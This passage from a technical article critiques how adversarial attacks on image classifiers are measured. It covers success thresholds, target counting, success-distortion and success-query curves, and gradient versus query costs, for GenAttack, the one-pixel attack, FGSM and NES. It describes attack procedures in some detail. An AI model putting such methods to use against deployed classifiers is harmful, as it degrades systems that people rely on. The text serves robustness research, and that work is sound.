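Chitic and other researchers at the University of Luxembourg have used several thresholds for what is essentially one evolutionary attack:

| Experiment | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | A deliberately demanding definition of success |
| Ten ImageNet networks | 0.75 | The target must lead every other class by at least 0.5 |
| Comparison with BIM on ImageNet | 0.999 | Many of BIM's images scored this high, and Chitic wanted comparable images |

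The 0.75 threshold is used because it leaves at most 0.25 of the total score for all the other classes together. The 0.999 threshold was chosen specifically for the experiment on how the two attacks' images differ, and it would be a strange choice for measuring how often an attack works.

Raising the confidence threshold may add fewer generations than it seems. Chitic, Leprévost and Bernard's *Evolutionary algorithms deceive humans and machines at image classification* describes an attack that made a CIFAR-10 classifier label a dog as a horse. The horse score started at about 0.000006 and reached 0.5 after 26 generations, 0.9 after 32 and 0.95 after 34. "Dog" and "horse" together held nearly all of the score throughout, so the gap between their logits can be calculated from the scores. The attack closed a gap of 12 in the first 26 generations and opened a lead of 2.9 in the next eight, so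 it slowed only a little. A score of 0.999 requires a lead of 6.9, so at a similar pace, getting there from 0.5 would take more than twice as many generations as getting to 0.95. On the ten ImageNet networks, successful runs needed an average of 2,712 generations to reach the target label and 3,417, or 26% more, to reach a score of 0.75.

The success rate also depends on how repeated runs are counted. In *Evolutionary Algorithm-based images, humanly indistinguishable and adversarial against Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost ran their attack ten times on each of 90 image-target pairs. They report a 100% success rate because every pair succeeded at least once, but only 96.56% of the individual runs succeeded. The 100% figure applies to an attacker who can make ten attempts per pair. GenAttack's 96.5% comes from one attempt per pair, so it should be compared with the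 96.56%.

### Counting targets: the one-pixel attack

The one-pixel attack is well known partly for a success rate that is easy to misread. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allow the attacker to change a single pixel to any colour, which is an L0 budget of 1. Each candidate solution is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack finds good values by differential evolution:

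1. Create 400 random candidates.
2. Make a new candidate by combining three existing ones, chosen at random.
3. Compare the new candidate with one existing candidate, its "parent", and keep whichever gives the target the higher score.
4. Stop when the target's score passes 50%, or after 100 generations.

The standard formula for the second step adds half the difference between two candidates to a third. Su and colleagues print a plus sign instead of a minus sign. This is probably a misprint, because adding half the sum would tend to double the coordinates and put the pixel outside the image.

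They attacked 500 images on each of three networks, using Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. For each image, they tried all nine other classes as targets. On average, 68.36% of the images could be misclassified as at least one of them.

| Network | At least one of nine targets | A given target |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 19.82% |
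| Network in Network | 72.85% | 23.15% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 17.09% |
| Average | 68.36% | 20.02% |

An attacker who needs one particular label succeeds about 20% of the time. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, this is an average-case rate, while 68% is a best-case rate. The 20% is therefore the rate to compare with a random-target result such as GenAttack's, although the two attacks have completely different budgets.

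Converting one rate into the other requires the results for each image. If every target had an independent 20% chance of success, 87% of images would have at least one success. The actual figure is lower because the successes are concentrated on vulnerable images, some of which the attack can move into several classes.

### Which images count

Su and colleagues also attacked the original CIFAR-10 test set, where the success rate for a given target was only 3.56% to 6.00%. This experiment used only correctly classified images, whereas the first had included misclassified ones and treated the network's own label as the starting class. Networks often have low confidence on images they misclassify, so those images may be easier to push into another class. But the original test images were also cleaner, the networks were slightly different, and the targeted attack used a smaller population and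 half as many generations, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from leaving out misclassified images.

Counting the classifier's existing mistakes as successes raises an untargeted attack's success rate. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate and an attack fools it on half of the images it gets right. The success rate is 50% if the experimenter counts only correctly classified images, but 60% if they count all images and treat the existing mistakes as successes.

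Many researchers therefore leave out images that the classifier already gets wrong, as *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) does. Carlini and Wagner did so only on ImageNet, where the best-case rate would otherwise have been artificially high. Chitic uses both denominators in one table. The targeted rate of 96.8% covers all 1,000 runs, while the untargeted rate of 97.0% covers only the 966 that started from a correctly classified image. Because the denominators differ, the untargeted rate could be lower than the targeted rate, even though every targeted success also changes the label.

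### Averages that leave out the failures

A failed attack has no successful perturbation to measure, so researchers often average over the successes only, which can make a worse attack look better. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses on MNIST includes an example. Both attacks below try to keep the L2 change small, but one uses the margin between scores and the other the margin between logits.

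| Target | Score margin: success | Score margin: mean L2 change | Logit margin: success | Logit margin: mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest of the nine | 80% | 4.55 | 100% | 1.94 |
| Random | 44% | 3.22 | 100% | 3.47 |
| Hardest of the nine | 18% | 2.93 | 100% | 6.03 |

With the logit margin, harder targets need larger changes, as expected. With the score margin, the mean change gets smaller as the targets get harder, because more of the difficult cases fail and the average excludes failures. For random targets, the score margin appears to need smaller changes than the logit margin, although it fails on more than half of the pairs.

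For the same reason, FGSM's mean of 0.26, which covers only the 42% of random MNIST targets it reached, can't be compared with an average over all pairs.

Average confidence can mislead in the same way. On the all-convolutional network, Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with changing random pixels. Random search fooled 49.70% of images, against 68.71% for differential evolution, but its average confidence was higher, at 87.73% against 79.40%. It probably succeeded mainly on the most vulnerable images. The scoring also favored it, because Su and colleagues took its highest confidence from 100 attempts.

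A partial solution is to compare two attacks only on the pairs that both solved. Chitic did this to study the images from BIM and the evolutionary attack, leaving 437 of the 1,000 pairs. The two averages then cover the same pairs, but only the easier ones, and they don't measure how often each attack fails.

It is better to keep every pair and record each failure as "more than the limit". The mean then can't be calculated without making up a number for the failures, but the median depends only on the order of the values. FGSM fails on 58% of random MNIST targets even with unlimited ε, so it has no median perturbation there, and a table should list it as "not reached". On CIFAR-10 it succeeds on 51%, so the median exists, but it is close to the largest ε among the successes and therefore well above the published mean of 0.029.

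Including failures changes the median query count only slightly when an attack rarely fails. If we count GenAttack's 35 failures on CIFAR-10 as needing more than 100,000 queries, the median over all 1,000 pairs moves up only about 18 places in the list of successes ordered by query count.

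## How success depends on the perturbation budget

GenAttack's 96.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 applies to one budget, ε = 0.05. The success-distortion curve gives the success rate at every budget. The median perturbation is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%.

### Defining the curve

For each image-target pair, let d be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found, or infinity if it found none. The curve is then

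S(ε) = (number of pairs with d ≤ ε) / (number of pairs)

An attack that minimizes the perturbation gives the whole curve from one run per pair. Carlini and colleagues suggest sorting the adversarial images by distance and sweeping a threshold across them. An experimenter has to rerun a fixed-budget attack for each point, as Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) did with PGD in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*.

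These two ways of drawing the curve can disagree, because an attack on a given pair may reach the target at ε = 0.1 but miss it at 0.2. Separate runs then give a curve that falls, while the formula above still counts the pair as a success at 0.2 because the smaller perturbation is also within the larger budget.

### The shape for each attack

An ideal attack finds an adversarial image whenever one exists within the perturbation budget ε. Its success rate can't fall as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by a smaller one. If a measured success rate does fall, the cause is chance or a weakness in the attack, not that the classifier has become harder to fool.

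FGSM's success rate can fall as ε grows because FGSM moves the image along a single line, and ε sets only the distance. If the logits are linear and no pixel has reached 0 or 1, this line can enter and leave the target class's region at most once each, so FGSM succeeds on each pair over one continuous range of budgets or not at all. Its success rate at ε is the share of pairs whose line has entered the target region minus the share whose line has left it.

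Here is an example with five invented pairs:

| Pair (invented data) | FGSM reaches the target when ε is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 and 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.08 and 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 and 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.22 and 0.40 |
| 5 | never |

FGSM succeeds on three pairs at ε = 0.11, two at 0.15, two at 0.25, one at 0.30 and none at 0.45.

An iterated attack can reverse direction after it overshoots, so its success curve should stay close to the ideal one if its steps are small enough. But experimenters often set the step size to a fixed fraction of ε, which makes the steps larger as the budget grows.

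A larger perturbation budget, ε, gives a genetic algorithm with a query limit more adversarial images to find. It also speeds up the search, because GenAttack's mutations are proportional to ε. In the earlier linear comparison, where each of 784 pixels changes the target's lead at a rate of m or −m, the best child gained about 1.3m per generation at ε = 0.3 and would gain about 0.65m at ε = 0.15.

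Suppose the target needs a gain of 100m. The largest possible gain is 118m at ε = 0.15 and 235m at ε = 0.3, so an adversarial image exists at both budgets. If the search kept its initial rate of progress, it would take 154 generations (770 queries) at ε = 0.15 and 77 generations (385 queries) at ε = 0.3. With a limit of 500 queries, it would succeed only at the larger budget. The real difference would be greater, because at ε = 0.15 the search needs 85% of the largest possible gain, and mutations increasingly undo earlier progress as the gain approaches its maximum.

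A larger budget also enlarges the search space. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) counts the possible perturbations as (2k + 1)ⁿ, where n is the number of pixel values and k is the maximum number of levels, out of 255, by which each can change. For an MNIST digit this comes to about 10¹³³⁹ at ε = 0.1 and 10¹⁷¹³ at ε = 0.3, ignoring clipping. The search is probably less difficult than these numbers suggest, because any search tests only a tiny part of either space and, if the decision boundary is fairly flat, a larger share of the larger space is adversarial.

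Coarse mutations are a more realistic problem, because a mutation of up to 0.3 can jump over a narrow target region that smaller mutations would hit. GenAttack's success rate should therefore rise steeply with the budget and then flatten, perhaps dipping slightly at large budgets. This is a prediction, since the GenAttack results described earlier cover only one budget for each small dataset. A small dip could also be due to chance, because a success rate near 96.5% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

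### Measured targeted curves

Ramé measured how the targeted success rate changes with the budget ε for FGSM and for an iterated attack with ten steps of size ε/10, using a small convolutional network for each dataset. The target was always the class that the network scored lowest. The CIFAR-10 network took pixel values from −1 to 1, so the CIFAR-10 budgets below are half of those in Ramé's tables.

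| MNIST ε | FGSM | Iterated | CIFAR-10 ε | FGSM | Iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0.005 | 0% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.05 | 7% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 23% | 0.10 | 6% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 97% | 0.15 | 4% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 100% | 0.25 | 4% | 76% |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM's success rate rises to 7% and then falls to 4%. On MNIST, it is still rising at ε = 0.5. Ramé writes that success peaks at 14% at ε = 0.2 and then declines because of overshooting, but the accompanying table lists only 1% at ε = 0.2 and shows no decline. Overshooting is clearest on Ramé's 20-class face-recognition network, where FGSM's targeted success fell from 76% at ε = 0.1 to 23% at ε = 0.5, while the iterated attack stayed at 100%.

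FGSM does much worse here than in Carlini and Wagner's tests, where it reached about half of the random targets. The lowest-scored class is usually a harder target than a random one. Ramé also used the same ε for every image, while Carlini and Wagner chose the best ε for each image-target pair.

The iterated attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 also falls as the budget grows, from 81% to 76%, which couldn't happen with an ideal attack. The step size is a likely cause. At ε = 0.25, each step moves a pixel by 0.025, while Carlini and Wagner's iterated attack needed a total perturbation of only 0.014 for an average random target. With smaller steps, the success rate would probably have stayed level or risen.

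On MNIST, the iterated attack's success rate rises from 23% at ε = 0.2 to 97% at ε = 0.3. This fits Carlini and Wagner's mean perturbation of 0.26 for the hardest target. At 0.3, which is also GenAttack's MNIST budget, a ten-step gradient-sign attack reaches even the lowest-scored class almost every time. The networks differ, but GenAttack's 100% success on random targets at that budget looks like weak evidence that its search is exceptionally good. Its success rate at 0.2 would be more informative.

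Stronger attacks on defended networks tend to give smoother curves. In *SDM* (2026), Auto-PGD's success rate on a defended CIFAR-10 network rises at every step across six budgets, from 31.81% at ε = 4/255 to 99.60% at 24/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots targeted L∞ curves for CIFAR-10 defences under both white-box and score-based attacks, the kind of graph needed for a comparison with GenAttack.

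### Searching for the smallest budget

To find the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget L∞ attack works on each image, Cinà and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run the attack at ε = 1/255.
2. Double ε after a failure or halve it after a success, until there is one budget that fails and a larger one that works.
3. Try the midpoint between those two budgets, and keep narrowing the gap in the same way.
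4. Stop after ten runs and keep the smallest perturbation that worked.

If an MNIST pair needs ε = 0.19, a ten-run search fails at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255 and succeeds at 64. The remaining three runs fail at 48 levels and succeed at 56 and 52, so the reported ε is 52/255, or 0.204, about 7% too high. If a CIFAR-10 pair needs ε = 0.014, the search succeeds on its third run, at 4/255, and the remaining seven runs reduce the error to below 0.0001. Ten runs are therefore enough for CIFAR-10, which Cinà and colleagues used, but an MNIST experiment should start from a larger ε.

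The search is reliable only if an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one, which is not true of FGSM. For pair 1 in the invented data, the search would test 0.063 and then 0.125, miss the range between 0.07 and 0.12 where the attack succeeds, and record a failure. Trying many closely spaced values of ε is safer for FGSM. With a genetic algorithm, one unlucky run can make the search discard a budget that would have worked, so failed runs near the boundary are worth repeating.

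A comparison should search over ε for both attacks or for neither. In the invented data, FGSM reaches one target in five at a fixed ε of 0.30, but four in five if the experimenter can choose any ε up to 0.30 for each pair. A genetic algorithm that reaches three in five at a fixed ε of 0.30 would beat FGSM at that same fixed ε, but lose if only FGSM were given the search.

The published perturbation sizes are not directly comparable. The iterated attack's mean of 0.19 for random MNIST targets comes from a search over ε, while GenAttack ran only at ε = 0.30. These figures don't show that GenAttack needs larger perturbations, because nothing in the attack rewarded smaller ones. Settling the question would require running GenAttack again at smaller budgets, which would take more queries. Measuring the L∞ norm of its final perturbations would not be enough, because a single pixel changed by the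 full 0.30 gives a norm of 0.30.

### Equal L∞ budgets, unequal distortion

Two attacks with the same L∞ budget can change an image by very different amounts overall. On an MNIST digit at ε = 0.3, an unclipped FGSM perturbation has an L2 length of 8.4, as calculated earlier. Uniform random noise between −0.3 and 0.3 has a variance of 0.03 per pixel, so its L2 length is about √(784 × 0.03) = 4.8. A candidate in GenAttack's first generation changes only about 39 pixels and has an L2 length of about 1.1, though this length grows during the search.

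MNIST's black background reduces all of these lengths. A black pixel can't get any darker, so clipping cancels every downward change to it. If half of the changes point downwards on an all-black image, the squared length is halved and the length falls by a factor of √2:

| Perturbation at ε = 0.3 on 784 pixels | L2 length on a mid-grey image | L2 length on a black image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.4 | 5.9 |
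| Uniform random noise | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| GenAttack's first generation, ρ = 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Ramé measured an average L2 length of 5.8 for targeted FGSM on real digits at ε = 0.3, against an estimate of 5.9. Clipping affects white strokes in the same way. Colour photographs contain far fewer pure black or white values, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, Ramé's FGSM perturbations kept about 99% of their unclipped length.

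Clipping matters for the search as well as for the measurement. About half of GenAttack's first mutations to black pixels have no visible effect.

A more successful attack can also cause less distortion. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Ramé's iterated attack reached 97% of its targets with an average L2 length of 4.3, while FGSM reached 9% with 5.8. The iterated attack sometimes reverses direction on a pixel, which leaves some pixels changed by less than ε. Even strong attacks make many changes of the full ε, though. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 of AutoAttack's L∞ adversarial images and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly ε or −ε. A perturbation with that share of full-size changes has an L2 length of at least 84% of the maximum for that ε.

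The stopping rule also affects the distortion. Ramé tested SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, with targeted labels on MNIST at ε = 0.3. When the attack stopped at the first success, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 4.3 and the average confidence was 46%. When it ran for all 1,000 steps, the length rose to about 5.5 and the confidence to 98%. GenAttack's early stopping would therefore help make its distortion appear smaller than that of a PGD attack that takes every step.

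An experimenter can limit two norms at once. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) combines a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, with a cap on the change to any one pixel. It also compares two attacks on the same images after matching the L1 distortion they actually produced. The same approach would work for a gradient-sign attack and a genetic algorithm, with L2 as the second norm. At the least, a table of results at equal L∞ budgets should include the L2 lengths.

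### Budgets that are too large

An L∞ budget of 0.5 is too large for a meaningful test of robustness, because the attacker can erase the original digit. Every pixel value from 0 to 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which is wrong for about 90% of images when ten classes are equally common, so no classifier can keep more than about 10% accuracy against an ideal attack. If that label is 8, a targeted attack toward 8 can also succeed from any starting digit.

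An MNIST digit keeps some contrast if the budget ε is below 0.5. An attacker can raise the black background to ε and lower the white strokes to 1 − ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε. This is 0.4 at ε = 0.3, so the digit is still readable, and 0.2 at ε = 0.4. A budget of only 0.3 can turn a low-contrast photograph uniformly grey if all its pixel values lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.03 to 0.05 are far smaller.

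Large budgets are still useful for checking the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on 100% of images. At ε = 1 the budget allows any valid image, so an ideal targeted attack can reach any label that the classifier gives to at least one valid image. If the success rate of an iterated or genetic attack levels off well below 100%, the likely causes are a bug, a poor step size or too few queries. FGSM's success rate, however, can level off or decline even when the code is correct.

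### Reducing the curve to one number

Comparing curves by eye is imprecise, so Cinà and colleagues summarise each one with the optimality score mentioned earlier, which they calculate from areas. They plot accuracy under attack against ε, which for untargeted attacks is the success-distortion curve turned upside down. They also combine all the attacks in the benchmark into a "best" attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. The score is

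optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

where:

- ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images;
- ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves no image correctly classified;
- A and A* are the areas under the accuracy curves of the tested attack and the best attack, from 0 to ε₀.

Cinà and colleagues print the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ₀, and that accuracy would be zero for the best attack. Their text describes the term as the accuracy on unaltered images, and Scionis and colleagues print the formula that way.

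The score is easier to calculate from individual images. Each correctly classified image contributes the amount by which its perturbation falls short of ε₀, and a failure contributes nothing. This example has four images, all correctly classified at first, and ε₀ = 0.30:

| Image (invented data) | Best perturbation | Tested attack's perturbation | Best attack's contribution | Tested attack's contribution |
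|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.30 | failed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The tested attack scores 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The areas A = 0.225 and A* = 0.20 give the same score, (0.30 − 0.225)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 75%.

The example also shows how an unusually hard image can make a mediocre attack look nearly optimal. The tested attack fails on image 4, but this doesn't lower its score because the best attack's contribution there is also zero. As the hardest image, image 4 also sets ε₀. If it needed a perturbation of 0.90 instead of 0.30, the tested attack would score 2.10/2.20, or 95%, with no change to its own results. Readers should therefore look at the curve as well as the score.

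For targeted attacks, the natural replacement for accuracy is the share of pairs that have not yet reached their targets. If no pair starts at its target, the score is the area under the attack's success-distortion curve divided by the area under the best attack's curve. Cinà and colleagues tested only untargeted, gradient-based attacks, so GenAttack has no published score of this kind.

### Rankings that change with ε

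The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget, so a comparison at a single budget can mislead. Croce and colleagues tested two untargeted attacks on an undefended MNIST network with L2 budgets. One was PGD from a single starting point, and the other was DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards an estimated decision boundary to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. At ε = 1.0, PGD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 50.8%, compared with 58.6% for DeepFool. At ε = 2.0, DeepFool was stronger, reducing accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 10.6% for PGD.

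Rankings of defences also change with the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. They also tested ten ImageNet models under L∞, and all ten moved by at least two places.

Two CIFAR-10 defences show how a ranking can change with the budget. At the standard L2 budget of ε = 0.5, a defence trained against L∞ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy, and one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. Their accuracy curves cross at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues also score each defence over its whole curve, dividing the area under it by the area for a hypothetical defence that does as well on each image as the best real one. By this measure, the defence trained against all three attack types is slightly ahead, at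 60.4% to 59.5%.

Changing the norm can matter more than changing ε. The defence with the best whole-curve score under L∞ ranked 16th of 20 under L2. Another defence, trained against L1 attacks, ranked third under L2 and 16th under L∞.

These rankings, like Cinà and colleagues' scores, are for untargeted attacks. Ramé's data include a small targeted example on MNIST. Ramé ran the same iterated attack on the main network and on one of the same design trained on a third of the digits. At ε = 0.2, the attack reached 23% of targets on the main network and 35% on the other. At ε = 0.3, it reached 97% and 87%. The main network therefore looks more robust than the other only at the smaller budget.

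## Counting the cost: gradients, queries and running time

More computation can raise an attack's success rate, just as a larger perturbation budget can. But gradient-sign attacks use computation to calculate gradients, while genetic algorithms use it to query the classifier, and there is no fixed rate for converting between gradients and queries.

### What each attack uses

FGSM needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An iterated attack with k steps needs k of each. Checking the final image takes one more forward pass. A genetic algorithm uses only forward passes, one for each candidate it scores.

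GenAttack's median of 996 queries on MNIST corresponds to the 166 generations calculated earlier if the attack scores all six candidates in every generation. If it stores the elite's score instead, each generation after the first needs only five new queries, and the same total covers 199 generations.

Some of an attack's forward and backward passes are easy to miss. Cinà and colleagues found attack code that used two backward passes to compute the gradient of the difference between two logits, when one is enough. In their benchmark, FGSM used about 40 forward and 20 backward passes on CIFAR-10 because they ran it repeatedly to find the smallest successful ε.

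### Exchange rates

Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes equally and allow 2,000 in total, or about 1,000 gradient steps. By this count, GenAttack's 996 queries equal 498 gradient steps, and its CIFAR-10 median of 804 queries equals 402. This is a sensible way to count for someone running the network on their own computer, since computing derivatives for the image takes roughly as much arithmetic as computing the scores.

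Gradient-sign attacks need far fewer passes. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, by Bhagoji, He and colleagues, reports results for a white-box iterated attack with random targets. On two MNIST networks, the attack reached about 99% of targets in 40 steps, or 80 passes. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it reached all of them in ten steps, or 20 passes. GenAttack's medians are 12 times as high on MNIST and 40 times as high on CIFAR-10, although the networks were different.

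An attacker who can only submit images cannot run a backward pass at all, but can estimate each derivative by finite differences:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ [L(x + h e_i) − L(x − h e_i)] / 2h

Here e_i changes only pixel value i, and h is a small number. Each derivative takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 1,568 queries for MNIST and 6,144 for CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a version that needs fewer queries, which changes eight randomly chosen pixel values together and measures their average derivative.

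| How the attacker gets one gradient | Cost on MNIST | GenAttack's median, in gradients | Cost on CIFAR-10 | GenAttack's median, in gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward and one backward pass | 2 | 498 | 2 | 402 |
| Finite differences, groups of eight | 196 | 5.1 | 768 | 1.05 |
| Finite differences, one value at a time | 1,568 | 0.64 | 6,144 | 0.13 |

The same 996 queries are therefore equivalent to 498 gradients for an attacker who has the weights, but to less than one gradient for an attacker who doesn't. No single conversion between queries and gradients suits both cases, so it is better to report forward and backward passes separately.

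On MNIST, GenAttack's median query count is below that of a single gradient estimate only if the estimate uses two-sided differences. A one-sided estimate queries the original image once, then changes each pixel value in one direction only. It is less accurate but takes only 785 queries on MNIST, fewer than GenAttack's median. On CIFAR-10 it takes 3,073, still far more than GenAttack's median of 804.

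### Why a rough gradient is enough

GenAttack's low CIFAR-10 median shows that a targeted attack can succeed without an accurate gradient. The linear comparison used earlier suggests why. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.3, getting every sign right increases the target's lead by 235m. If a share p of the signs is right, the gain is (2p − 1) × 235m, because each wrong sign cancels a right one. A target that needs a gain of 100m therefore requires only 71% of the signs to be right. Halving ε to 0.15 raises this share to 92%.

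In Bhagoji and colleagues' targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, ten steps with rough gradient estimates worked far better than one step with an accurate estimate, for a similar number of queries. A single step using the full finite-difference gradient took 6,144 queries and succeeded 23.0% of the time, almost the same as the 23.5% for a single step with the true gradient. Ten steps using grouped estimates took 7,680 queries and succeeded 97.0% of the time.

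### Gradient-sign attacks without gradient access

GenAttack differs from a white-box gradient-sign attack in both the attacker's access and the search algorithm, so comparing them directly doesn't separate the two effects. A gradient-sign attack that estimates its gradients from scores can be compared with the white-box version to measure the effect of access, and with GenAttack to measure the effect of the algorithm.

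On the ResNet-32, ten steps with full finite differences matched the white-box attack's 100% success but took 61,440 queries. Access to the model's gradients therefore saved many queries but didn't raise the success rate. On MNIST, 40 steps with full finite differences also matched the white-box attack and took 62,720 queries. Estimates that used about 8,000 queries reached roughly 95% or 74% of targets, depending on how Bhagoji and colleagues combined the pixel values. These attacks always took every step, so stopping at the first success would have lowered their average number of queries.

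Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, used natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimate the gradient from random directions. Despite the name, their attack has no parents or crossover. It draws random patterns u_1 to u_n, adds and subtracts a little of each, and combines the results:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ_i u_i [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] / 2σ

F is the logarithm of the target's score and σ is the size of the test change. The attack then takes a projected gradient step with momentum.

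A gradient estimated from queries can be very rough. With 25 patterns, or 50 queries, on a CIFAR-10 image whose derivatives are all the same size, only about 54% of the signs would be right. The attack can still work because the errors partly cancel over many steps, much as GenAttack's small gains accumulate.

The table compares targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that use only the classifier's scores. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) reran NES and tested AutoZOOM, another attack that estimates gradients from random directions. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a simple random search.

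| Attack and experiment | Network | Limit on the change | Target | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack, Alzantot and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner's design | L∞ 0.05 | Random | 96.5% | Median 804, successes only |
| NES, Ilyas and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner's design | L∞ 0.05 | Random | 99.6% | Mean 4,910 |
| NES, Suya and colleagues | DenseNet | L∞ 0.05 | Least likely class | 98.8% | Mean 1,078, failures included |
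| AutoZOOM, Suya and colleagues | DenseNet | L∞ 0.05 | Least likely class | 92.9% | Mean 1,117, failures included |
| Grouped differences, Bhagoji and colleagues | ResNet-32 | L∞ 0.03 | Random | 97.0% | 7,680 for every image |
| SimBA, Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | None on L∞; mean L2 2.04 | Random | 100% | Median 297 |

Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to GenAttack's, but the query counts are hard to compare. Their NES attack failed on four of 1,000 images, with a limit of a million queries per image. If the mean of 4,910 queries includes those failures, they account for 4,000 of it, and the successful attacks averaged about 910. If it excludes them, the average over all attacks is nearly 8,900. GenAttack's lower median is therefore not good evidence that it searches more efficiently.

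Suya and colleagues left genetic attacks out of their experiments because the reported query counts were "not competitive" with those of gradient-estimating attacks. The published figures for small classifiers are inconclusive. GenAttack's median query counts are lower than the averages for both attacks that Suya and colleagues chose, which were 1,471 and 2,544 on MNIST. But medians are usually lower than means for this kind of data, and Suya and colleagues used harder targets. If we include queries from failed attacks, GenAttack needs at least 4,000 queries per success on CIFAR-10, against 1,091 for NES in their test.

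### Plain random search

Random search gives a simpler test of whether a genetic algorithm needs its population. SimBA keeps one image and works as follows:

1. Pick a pixel value at random that it hasn't tried before.
2. Raise it by a fixed step, and keep the change if the target's score rises.
3. Otherwise, try lowering it by the same step.
4. If neither change helps, leave the value alone and pick another.

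SimBA took a median of 297 queries on CIFAR-10, about a third of GenAttack's 804, but it had no L∞ budget. Its step of 0.2 moves each changed value four times as far as GenAttack allows. Its mean L2 change of 2.04 corresponds to about 100 changed values out of 3,072, and is within the maximum of 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8 that GenAttack's budget permits. Because the two attacks distribute their changes differently, they can't be ranked by these query counts.

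*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also keeps one image, but changes a randomly placed square of pixels at each step. The squares shrink as the search continues, and almost every pixel stays at the edge of the L∞ budget. In untargeted tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50, changing squares, with one sign per colour channel, took an average of 73 queries, while changing the same number of randomly scattered values, with independent signs, took 401. Both versions used the same search rule and always succeeded, so the difference came from the choice of changes.

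The linear comparison also suggests that GenAttack's population may waste queries. The best of five mutated copies gains about 1.3m on average. An attacker who instead tries one mutation at a time, keeping it if it helps, gains about 0.43m per query on average, or 2.2m over five queries. The one-at-a-time search does better because it can keep several improvements, while the genetic algorithm keeps only the best child as its elite. This advantage shrinks later in the search, when most mutations fail. The comparison also ignores crossover, which could combine improvements from several children.

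### Does crossover help?

The evidence that crossover helps is weak. Alzantot and colleagues didn't test GenAttack without crossover. *A Black-box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm* (2019) uses the same kind of crossover, mixing individual values from two parents, and justifies it only by the expectation that it will combine more beneficial changes.

*An Improved Genetic Algorithm and Its Application in Neural Network Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that better crossover reduces the number of iterations. Its method tries one crossover point after another, computes the fitness of each resulting child and keeps the best. If there is one gene per MNIST pixel, producing a single child this way can take up to 783 queries, so the attack could easily use more queries in total despite running fewer iterations.

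*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) lists "no crossover" as an option for its five-pixel attack. Its crossover mixes a candidate with the one it is meant to replace, so omitting that step doesn't test GenAttack's crossover between two parents.

An experiment comparing GenAttack with and without crossover could add a random search that applies the same mutations to a single image. All three would need the same fitness function, budget and query limit. If the random search did as well as the others, the population's only benefit would be that several candidates could be scored at once.

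### Success-query curves

A median is only one point on the success-query curve, which gives the success rate for every number of queries:

S(q) = (number of pairs that succeed within q queries) / (number of pairs)

In its published results, GenAttack reached 50% of targets on MNIST within 996 queries and 100% within 100,000. On CIFAR-10, it reached about 48% within 804 queries and 96.5% within 100,000. The 48% figure is half of 96.5%, because 804 is the median query count for successful attacks only.

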